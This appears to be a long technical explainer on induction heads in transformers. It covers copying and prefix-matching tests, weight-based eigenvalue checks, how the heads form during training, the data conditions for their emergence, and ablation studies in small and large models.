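### Checking that the head copies

A prefix-matching score uses only the attention pattern, so it measures the QK circuit. The direct way to check the OV circuit is through the logits. If a head attends from position $i$ to a token $b$ at position $j$, that attention adds

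$$A_{ij}\; u_b^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the logit of $b$, where $u_b^{\top}$ is the row of $W_U$ for $b$ and layer normalisation is again left out. For an induction head this number should be positive and larger than the head's effect on other tokens. Olsson and colleagues turn it into a copying score, which runs from −1 if the head raises only other tokens in the sample to 1 if it raises only the attended one.

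In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that induction would predict, then lower its logit relative to others. Someone searching by attention alone would count them as induction heads.

Using both tests can shorten the list considerably. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured both scores for all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and required a head to be in the top 5% on each. About 51 heads pass each test, but only seven passed both. If the scores were unrelated, two or three would be expected to pass both, so the scores seem loosely related in this model.

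*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives another reason to include the OV circuit. In its search for training examples that promote induction heads, a probe based on prefix matching alone did worse than one that used the whole head.

Many studies skip the copying test. For example, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) states that one should in principle show both prefix matching and copying, but uses the prefix-matching score as a proxy and selects the 50 highest-scoring heads.

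The logit check can also miss induction heads, because it follows only the direct path from the head to the output. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that helps with translation. It has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. They suspect that later layers process its output before it affects the prediction. A low positive copying score is therefore weaker evidence that a head is not an induction head than a clearly negative score.

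### Tests that use only the weights

In small models one can test for copying without running the model. The test uses the matrix $M_{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$ defined earlier. Suppose a vector $v$, which represents a weighted mixture of tokens, satisfies $M_{OV} v = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive. Attending to that mixture then raises the logits of the same mixture. Elhage and colleagues therefore look for OV circuits whose eigenvalues $\lambda$ are mostly positive. A convenient summary is

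$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and should be near 0 for a random matrix.

Computing the eigenvalues directly would be very slow with a vocabulary of 50,000. But $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so we can get them from $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ instead, which is a 64-by-64 matrix if the head has 64 dimensions.

The same test applies to the matching matrix $M$, whose eigenvalues should also be mostly positive if the head matches equal tokens. When Elhage and colleagues plotted their heads on both measures, all the induction heads scored high on both. This result is informative even though, as they acknowledge, it might look circular. They had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition does not make eigenvalues positive.

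Positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying. Here is a counterexample with two tokens, where each column gives the effect of attending to one of them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second's by 1. The test shows only that the matrix copies on average, because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries. It also picks out all kinds of copying heads, not just induction heads. Ten of the 12 heads in a one-layer model passed it, though one-layer models of this type have no induction heads.

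For larger models with rotary embeddings, Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a different measure. Let $R(\Delta)$ be the rotation for two tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart. The measure compares the part of the QK circuit that changes with distance to the part that does not:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top} (R(\Delta) - I) W_K \rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert^2},$$

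where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, and the norm squares and adds all the entries. An induction head has to match tokens at any distance, so its $\rho$ should be low.

Bento found this pattern in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 7% of heads by $\rho$ in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only within the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B. Many heads with low $\rho$ are not induction heads, so $\rho$ can be used to find candidates but not to confirm them.

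### Scores on ordinary text

Tests on random tokens show what a head can do, but people use models on ordinary text. The induction score in Luger and colleagues' tool measures the same attention pattern on a standard dataset. Wherever a text contains a token A followed by B and later repeats that pair, the tool measures the attention from the second A to the first B. The score is the average over all such cases.

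The induction score shows that a head follows the pattern on realistic input, but it can also be high for a head that attends to B because B is a likely word after A. The prefix-matching score rules out that explanation, but a head may score well on it yet rarely do induction in practice. A head that scores well on both is therefore a better candidate for an induction head than one that scores well on only one.

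Anyone can now look up induction scores for many open models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (June 2026) announced public dashboards on the website Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. As an example, they ranked the heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, 192 by their count, by induction score and opened one of the highest-scoring. In a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", this head attends from each token of the name to the token that followed it in the previous occurrence.

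The dashboards do not replace a copying test. According to the documentation for Anthropic's open-source code, *headvis*, every metric for ranking heads comes from the attention matrix, so an induction score from this code does not measure what a head writes. To use the code on another model, a user must supply the parts that run the model and extract its attention. Anthropic does not maintain the repository.

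### How the scores can mislead

Heads do not fall neatly into two classes, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows how many decisions this can involve. The study sorts the heads by score and finds the "elbow", where the curve bends most, among the top 20%. It then keeps

$$K = \max\bigl(\min(K_{\text{elbow}}, K_{0.1}),\, K_{0.3}\bigr)$$

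heads, where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. If the elbow is at rank 20, 35 heads score above 0.1 and 24 score above 0.3, the rule keeps 24. Other reasonable thresholds would give other answers. Taking the top 50 heads is simpler, but it would return 50 heads even from an untrained model with no induction heads at all. It is therefore worth checking whether a result survives a change of cut-off.

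A high induction score also does not show that a head matters for a given task. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) disabled heads one at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B to find those that most affected its use of information in the prompt. Only one of the eight most important heads was among the ten with the highest induction scores, and the two most important ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336 by that score. This is one task in one small model, and induction heads may matter more elsewhere.

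Low scores can also mislead. Both scores count only exact repeats of a token, so they can miss heads that match by meaning or sound, including one Luger and colleagues found that matches rhymes.

Finally, one head can have several jobs. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in computing the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, they found three behaviours:

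- From a newline, it attends to a previous newline. This is the line-width behaviour.
- From the second part of a year, it attends to the first. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- From a later piece of a long word, it attends to an earlier piece, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct inside the head too. But the description was incomplete, because it missed a limit that the researchers had not seen in the examples. When they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

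A test on repeated random tokens can show that a head does induction, but it would reveal little about anything else the head does, because random sequences contain few years or long words split across tokens.

### Replacing a head with a program

A more demanding test of an explanation is to write it as a program and replace the head with the program. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They summarised each head's attention on short children's stories and asked a language model to write a Python function that predicts the attention from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

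They scored each program by comparing its predicted weights $\hat{A}$ with the real ones:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

At the final position of A B C A, a program for exact induction would put a weight of 1 on B. This attention pattern scores 0.90 against the idealised head at $\beta = 4$ but only 0.31 at $\beta = 1$, even though the head attends most to B in both cases.

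The best programs reached a median score as high as 70%. Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention patterns of the best-fitted heads with the programs' predictions and left the OV circuits unchanged. Doing this for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by as little as 16%.

Many of the well-fitted heads mostly attend to the first token, which makes this result less impressive than it appears. In TinyLlama-1.1B, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs was no better than deleting them. Hayes and colleagues conclude that those heads contributed little.

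Attention to the first token can make induction heads hard to find. Suppose a head attends to the first token at nine positions out of ten and does perfect induction at the tenth. A program that always attends to the first token would score 9/11, or 0.82, but miss the induction entirely. The comparison between program and head should therefore also include text that contains repeats.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more targeted version of the test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood trained two-layer attention-only models, replaced the attention of each head in the circuit with an idealised pattern, and measured how much of the loss caused by removing the head the pattern recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches and otherwise to the first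 token recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

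## Watching induction heads form during training

The tests described so far need only a finished model. When developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, an investigator can run the same tests on each copy to find when a head began to do induction. If induction heads cause some ability, that ability should improve as they form, and anything that makes them form earlier should also make it improve earlier.

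### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured each head's prefix-matching score and each model's in-context learning score, which is the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with at most 1.16 times before the change.

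Induction heads appeared in the same window. The loss curve also has a small bump there, its only non-convex part. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning. Before the window, loss mostly stopped falling at around the 50th token of a text, and afterwards it kept falling well beyond that, so the change in in-context learning does not depend on choosing tokens 50 and 500.

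Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions before and after the window, using the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. Most of the differences were at repeated tokens. "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and its last token, "leys", became much easier to predict. In the first "Mrs Potter", "Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicted that name again. This error is more informative than the improvement because few kinds of learning besides copying would cause it, while many would make "leys" easier to predict.

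Olsson and colleagues also checked other explanations. The change did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and it also occurred in small models trained on a different dataset. But they concede that the formation of induction heads and the fall in loss could have a common cause. Induction heads require the model to compose layers. If it learns to do this in general at this point, it could acquire several other mechanisms at the same time, and those might account for much of the fall in loss.

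"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives two more reasons for caution. Each large model had only about 15 checkpoints, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. The mechanism could also change while the in-context learning score stays constant, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and keeping the loss at token 500 lower by 0.4 nats may require new mechanisms. The case for induction heads as the mechanism is therefore stronger at the time of the change than at the end of training.

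### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues' second argument comes from an experiment that makes induction easier to learn. They replaced each head's key at position $j$ with a mixture of the keys at $j$ and $j-1$:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own value of $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, which maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, a head with $\sigma(\alpha)$ near 0 has the key for the first A at position 2, where B is. The query from the final A can match that key, so the head can copy B without needing a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

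With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. One-layer models have no earlier attention layer to compose with, so learning to compose layers, the possible common cause, cannot explain their improvement.

The result is weaker evidence about large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, because large models can use composition for many other things. Smearing would also equally help a head that looks for one particular pair of neighbouring tokens, so it is not specific to induction.

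### Closer checkpoints and transplanted circuits

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined two models using more closely spaced checkpoints than earlier work. In these models, the score for attending to the previous token jumped from 0.37 at training step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction, in-context learning and K-composition followed within the same window, between 1 and 4 billion tokens, so the changes still coincided.

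The timing differs between models, however. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models with about a billion active parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens of the Pile dataset and 20 to 23 billion tokens of the DCLM dataset. It warns against confusing this with another change, in which heads begin to put much of their attention on the first token. In the models trained on DCLM, that change was only half complete after 264 and 419 billion tokens.

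Installing the circuit in an untrained model can test for a common cause, which closer checkpoints cannot rule out. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer "donor" model on 100 million words of English. They copied parts of it into an otherwise random model, gave it a new tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix, and trained it on 30 million words of different English text. The table shows how much of the full donor's advantage over a random start each version kept.

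| Starting weights | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| Full donor | 100% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads, four induction heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer only | 14% |
| Full donor with the first layer and the six circuit heads randomised | 6% |
| Circuit built by hand | 102% |

The first layer matters because its MLP writes a constant vector that the circuit's heads need. The hand-built circuit used a few measurements of the donor but none of its weights. It lowered perplexity to 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. This is good evidence that the circuit itself causes an early improvement, since nothing else the donor had learned was necessary.

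Most of the advantage disappeared once the randomly initialised model had formed its own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words. The experiment also measured the overall perplexity of a model with 127 million parameters, not how much its loss fell over the course of a text, so it does not show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction.

### Why the change is sudden

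*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied in-context classification in a minimal attention-only network. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Reddy modelled an induction head with three parameters, which set its attention scores directly.

One explanation for the suddenness is that the circuit has several parts, each of little use without the others. Suppose the circuit's strength is a product $abc$, and training reduces the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

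$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc,$$

which is tiny while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all three start at 0.1, they take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, when the product is still only 0.125. They need just 1.4 more to reach 0.9, which raises the product to 0.73. But if $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the loss starts falling at once, and $a$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a model of this kind to interpret an experiment. They showed two-layer attention-only transformers two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the transformer had to find the matching image and copy its label. It first learned to guess between the two labels, which gave 50% accuracy, and its accuracy later jumped to 99.99%.

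Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with some of the circuit's computations fixed in their correct form from the start. They identified three parts that the model has to learn: the previous-token step, the matching and the copying. When they supplied the previous-token step and the matching, the model learned the copying smoothly. It learned the matching fairly smoothly when they supplied the other two parts. Supplying only a perfect previous-token attention pattern did not remove the jump. The model learned the matching more slowly when there were more image classes, and the copying more slowly when there were more labels.

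Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that even one part of the circuit can appear suddenly. They trained a single attention layer to output the token before each position, which is what the previous-token head does (they call it a copy head), and calculated the most probable attention pattern for different numbers of training sequences. With ordinary softmax attention, this pattern was uniform up to about 300 sequences and then switched to the correct one. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, it became uniform at about 100 sequences and then shifted gradually towards the correct one. Trained networks closely followed both predictions.

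Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition happens without warning as the amount of data increases. The jump is in the best solution for each amount of data, so it does not show that attention changes suddenly within a single training run. The theory also covers only one head without causal masking, trained on independent random tokens with the right answer supplied.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) present a different theory, which describes what happens during training. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. An induction head can predict such a sequence by averaging over what followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

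For this part of the work, they assumed an unlimited supply of chains, so that the model could not memorise them, and simplified the transformer until two numbers dominated its learning. $\delta$ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ is how strongly the second layer matches the current state to the states stored by the first layer. Both start at zero, and at that point the model predicts from the overall frequencies of the states.

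A rough calculation suggests that neither number helps without the other. A more exact one finds a weak pull on each:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1N.$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. The pull on $\delta$ exists because a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it has just left. To test this, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last state in each sequence. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

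In this account, both numbers grow steadily while the loss barely changes. Once they are around 1, the softmax rapidly concentrates attention on the matching states and the loss drops. Someone who measured the attention scores closely enough could in principle detect the circuit forming before the loss drops.

### What the training text has to contain

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider varied the number of sequences per update, $B$, and the number of tokens per sequence, $C$. Induction heads began to form after approximately

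$$N_{\mathrm{tokens}} = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the original study is therefore no universal constant. (The formula also predicts when the scores start to rise, which comes before the circuit reaches its final size.)

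In ordinary text, longer sequences thus lead to induction heads after fewer updates but more tokens. In artificial tasks, longer sequences take more updates. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that longer contexts slow the process, and in Gibson and colleagues' theory, the waiting time in their simplified setting is proportional to $N/\log N$. Increasing $N$ from 1,024 to 4,096 states would multiply the wait by about 3.3. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts make the right token harder to find but also supply more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repeated pairs. In their experiments, the benefits seem to outweigh the difficulty.

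They also generated training text from a table of word-pair statistics and controlled two properties of its repetition. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that was followed by a different token B. Reliability is the probability that B follows A again. Reliability mattered more. A frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1 did not, even though 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

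The fitted boundary, where the best head's prefix-matching score is about 0.5, is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.1 this requires a reliability of 0.37, and at 0.01 it requires 0.89.

When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, repetition alone did not produce a head with a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures showed partial induction in those models, so the negative result depends on the measure used.

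### When memorising replaces induction

A model may also form an induction circuit and later stop using it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used the labelled-image task again, now with 12,800 classes. This time each class kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included an image from the query's class, so the model could either copy the label from the context or remember it.

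To see whether the model was copying labels from the context or remembering them from training, they exchanged the two labels in the context. If the classes normally labelled 24 and 25 are shown as 25 and 24, a copying model gives the new label and a remembering model gives the old one. Planting a false sum in a prompt tests the same thing. Early in training, the models copied. Copying and remembering then coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which remembering took over. Even then, the model needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the context, even if it was next to the wrong image.

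The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch and continued to attend to a label and copy it. The first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, which changed the label that the second layer copied. A head can therefore stop doing induction without a meaningful change in its own weights. Finding the circuit at an early checkpoint does not show that the finished model still uses it.

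The two strategies also helped each other. When labels varied at random between sequences, so that only copying could work, training stalled for a long time, but it went quickly if the researchers supplied the second layer from a model that had already learned to remember. Copying also persisted when the context contained the query image itself rather than another image from its class. In a 12-layer model, copying faded much more slowly and had not disappeared by the end of the experiment.

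Gibson and colleagues show how the variety of the training data affects this competition. They varied $K$, the number of different Markov chains in the training data, and found two thresholds:

- **Below about 94 chains**, the model memorises the chains and does not form an induction head.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000**, it forms an induction head first, but with enough training it goes over to memorising.
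- **Above about 7,000**, it should keep the induction head indefinitely.

The lower threshold arises because a model can memorise a small number of chains before an induction head forms. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the learning of previous-state attention, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. Close to 94 chains, models trained on the same chains with different random seeds either formed an induction head fairly early or did not form one during the experiment.

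They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the MLP that must turn a chain's identity into its transition probabilities. This threshold is less certain because no finite run can show that a model will never memorise. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how long the induction head lasts, while extrapolating from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000.

The memorising circuit also uses a head that attends to the previous state, so the strategy has to be identified from the second layer. In the memorising circuit, this layer attends broadly and averages information about all the neighbouring pairs into a single vector that identifies the chain, whereas an induction head attends to matches. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the model's predictions followed the other chain.

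Success on new chains does not prove that a model has an induction head. Memorising should fail on new chains, but the averaging circuit can also learn to predict them if the training data is varied enough and the vector has room for all 100 transition probabilities. To distinguish the strategies, an investigator still has to check where the second layer attends.

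## Switching heads off to measure what they contribute

A head can do perfect induction on random tokens and still make little difference to a model's predictions. To measure how much a trained model depends on a head, researchers remove the head's output and see how much worse the model does, a procedure called ablation. Olsson and colleagues considered their ablation results the strongest evidence they had that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Some later ablations support that claim and others weaken it, partly because they measure different things.

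### How to run an ablation

The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the head's output with zeros at every position. This can remove too much, because later layers may rely on a constant part of the output as well as the part that signals a match. Suppose one coordinate of the output is 12 where the head finds a match and 10 everywhere else. Zeroing removes both the useful difference of 2 and the constant 10. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output over some reference text. In this example, the average would be slightly above 10, so the substitution removes the signal and leaves the constant nearly unchanged.

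The reference text should cover varied material. If it contained only English-to-French prompts, the average could itself carry the information that the task is translation into French, and a translation test would then underestimate the head's contribution. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) averaged over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens, made from sentences in ten kinds of written and spoken English.

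Removing a head also changes the input to later heads, and therefore where they attend. Olsson and colleagues kept attention fixed with a pattern-preserving ablation. They first recorded every attention pattern in a normal run, then ran the model again with one head's output set to zero and all the patterns fixed at their recorded values. This measures the information a head passes on but not its influence on later attention. It is a poor test of a previous-token head, whose role in the induction circuit is to steer the induction head's attention. The fixed patterns preserve that steering, so the head can look unimportant even though the circuit fails without it.

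Removing almost any head may do some harm, so an ablation needs control heads. Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the whole model, then compared the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead removes the top 2% of heads within each layer, including layers that may do no induction.

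*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the single strongest induction head in small open models and compared the loss of copying ability with the effect of zeroing each of 24 random heads. Zeroing the induction head hurt copying significantly more in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. With 24 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, so the reported 0.04 is the most extreme result the test could give. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

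Switching off a head may have little effect because other heads do the same job. Suppose two induction heads each add 5 to the logit of the right token, and 99 other tokens have logits of 0. The loss is 0.004 with both heads, 0.51 with one and 4.6 with neither. Removing both heads therefore raises the loss by about 4.6, while adding up the effects of removing each one alone gives only about 1.

In this example the remaining head doesn't change its behaviour. In a real model, layer normalisation can also amplify what the remaining heads write, and Olsson and colleagues point out that an MLP may need information from only one of two heads. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that induction is unimportant. Removing a group of heads helps, but a larger group is more likely to include heads that also do something else.

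Heads of another type can also take over. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed heads that copy single tokens and found that models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim, because separate heads copy whole words or meanings. A test that accepts only exact copies would count these paraphrases as failures, even though a test of meaning might detect no loss.

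### What induction heads contribute in small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from models with up to six layers. They measured how each removal changed in-context learning, defined as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from when the heads began to form until the end of training.

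Ablation works especially well in these models. With no MLPs and the attention patterns frozen, only the heads can bring in earlier context, and their contributions to the logits are additive except for the final rescaling.

Removing most of the other heads increased the loss gap. Olsson and colleagues suggest this is because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and we remove a head that stores common word pairs. The losses might rise to 3.5 and 2.9, because copying can make up for more of the damage later in the text. The model is now worse at both positions, yet the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. It is therefore safer to report both losses along with the gap.

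The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can shift the input to an MLP and disrupt its neurons even if the head carried no information they needed. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the gap, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the compute for each run grows in proportion to the parameters. Testing each head by removing it alone therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute in a model 1,000 times larger.

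### The argument for larger models

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on the timing evidence from training and on three other arguments, one of which is that induction heads can do more than copy exactly. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number labels one of four types of line, each a month or colour followed by an animal or fruit. One head, which also passed the copying and prefix-matching tests on random tokens, directed about 65% of its attention from the colons to the labels of earlier lines of the same type. If the four types are equally common, a head that matched only the colon would direct about 25% of its attention there. This makes it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but a few examples cannot show how often they do.

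Another argument is that induction heads should make later tokens easier to predict, because a longer text gives them more earlier cases to copy from. Olsson and colleagues also saw no other mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model that could produce this effect. This is a good reason to think that induction heads contribute something in any model that has them, but it doesn't show how much they contribute in a large one.

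The last argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Both go through the same abrupt change in training, with similar loss gaps before and after it, so the simplest assumption is that the same mechanism is responsible. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that large models have enough heads to form many other mechanisms at the same time, which makes a common cause harder to rule out.

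They graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades apply to in-context learning in the sense of falling loss. Most of the later tests use few-shot tasks.

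### Removing induction heads during few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They mean-ablated the top 1% and then the top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B).

In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "P L P L", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to label pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The two-label version never reused a word from the query in a matching example, so "mango monkey" could not appear before "mango shark". The table gives accuracy in percent, using 10 examples with two labels and 20 with four. Guessing would give 50% and 25% respectively.

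| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
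| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every row. On repeated letters, removing about ten induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy by 32 percentage points, and removing about 31 lowered it nearly to the level of guessing.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks by comparing accuracy with ten examples to accuracy with none. When Llama had to decide whether a sentence expressed an opinion, the examples raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%. With 1% of heads removed, they raised it only from 52.7% to 60.7%. Removing those heads cut the benefit of the examples by 64%, compared with 12% when random heads were removed instead.

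These percentages can mislead when the original benefit is small. On film reviews, the reported fall was 113%, but the examples had helped by only 2.2 points. A better test on the same reviews replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model had to learn the labels from the prompt. Accuracy then fell from 94.0% to 70.7% when the induction heads were switched off, and to 93.0% when random heads were switched off instead.

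To check whether the attention pattern mattered, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. In Llama, this usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, but in InternLM2 it usually hurt more. On repeated letters, for example, blocking 3% of heads reduced InternLM2's accuracy to 61.2%, while removing them reduced it to 72.5%. A possible reason is that a blocked head must attend somewhere else and may write misleading information, while removing a head by mean ablation replaces its output with a fairly neutral average.

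The blocking experiment shows that these heads need to read the earlier labels, but not that they copy them. Ye and colleagues found that in off-by-one addition, heads can attend to earlier answers and write a signal to add 1. A head could likewise use the labels to identify the task.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* reports a similar ablation in SpiritLM, a model of speech and text built from Llama 2. Each prompt paired written sentences with recordings of them, then gave a new sentence for the model to speak. The researchers zeroed the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech tokens and, separately, the top 50 on text tokens. Both ablations greatly reduced the accuracy of the spoken words, while removing 50 random heads had only a small effect. Removing just the 25 heads in the speech group that were not in the text group reduced accuracy about as much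 as removing all 50.

The researchers describe the loss of in-context learning as complete in their abstract but as a "substantial drop" in their results. The loss may also not be specific to learning from examples. Each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds, so tokens often repeat, and heads that match repeated tokens might help the model produce any speech at all.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

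Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals and then gives a new country. If the new country's capital is not in the prompt, the model cannot copy it. The model has to recognise the task and retrieve the answer from what it learned in training. Some heads help by writing a vector that represents the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

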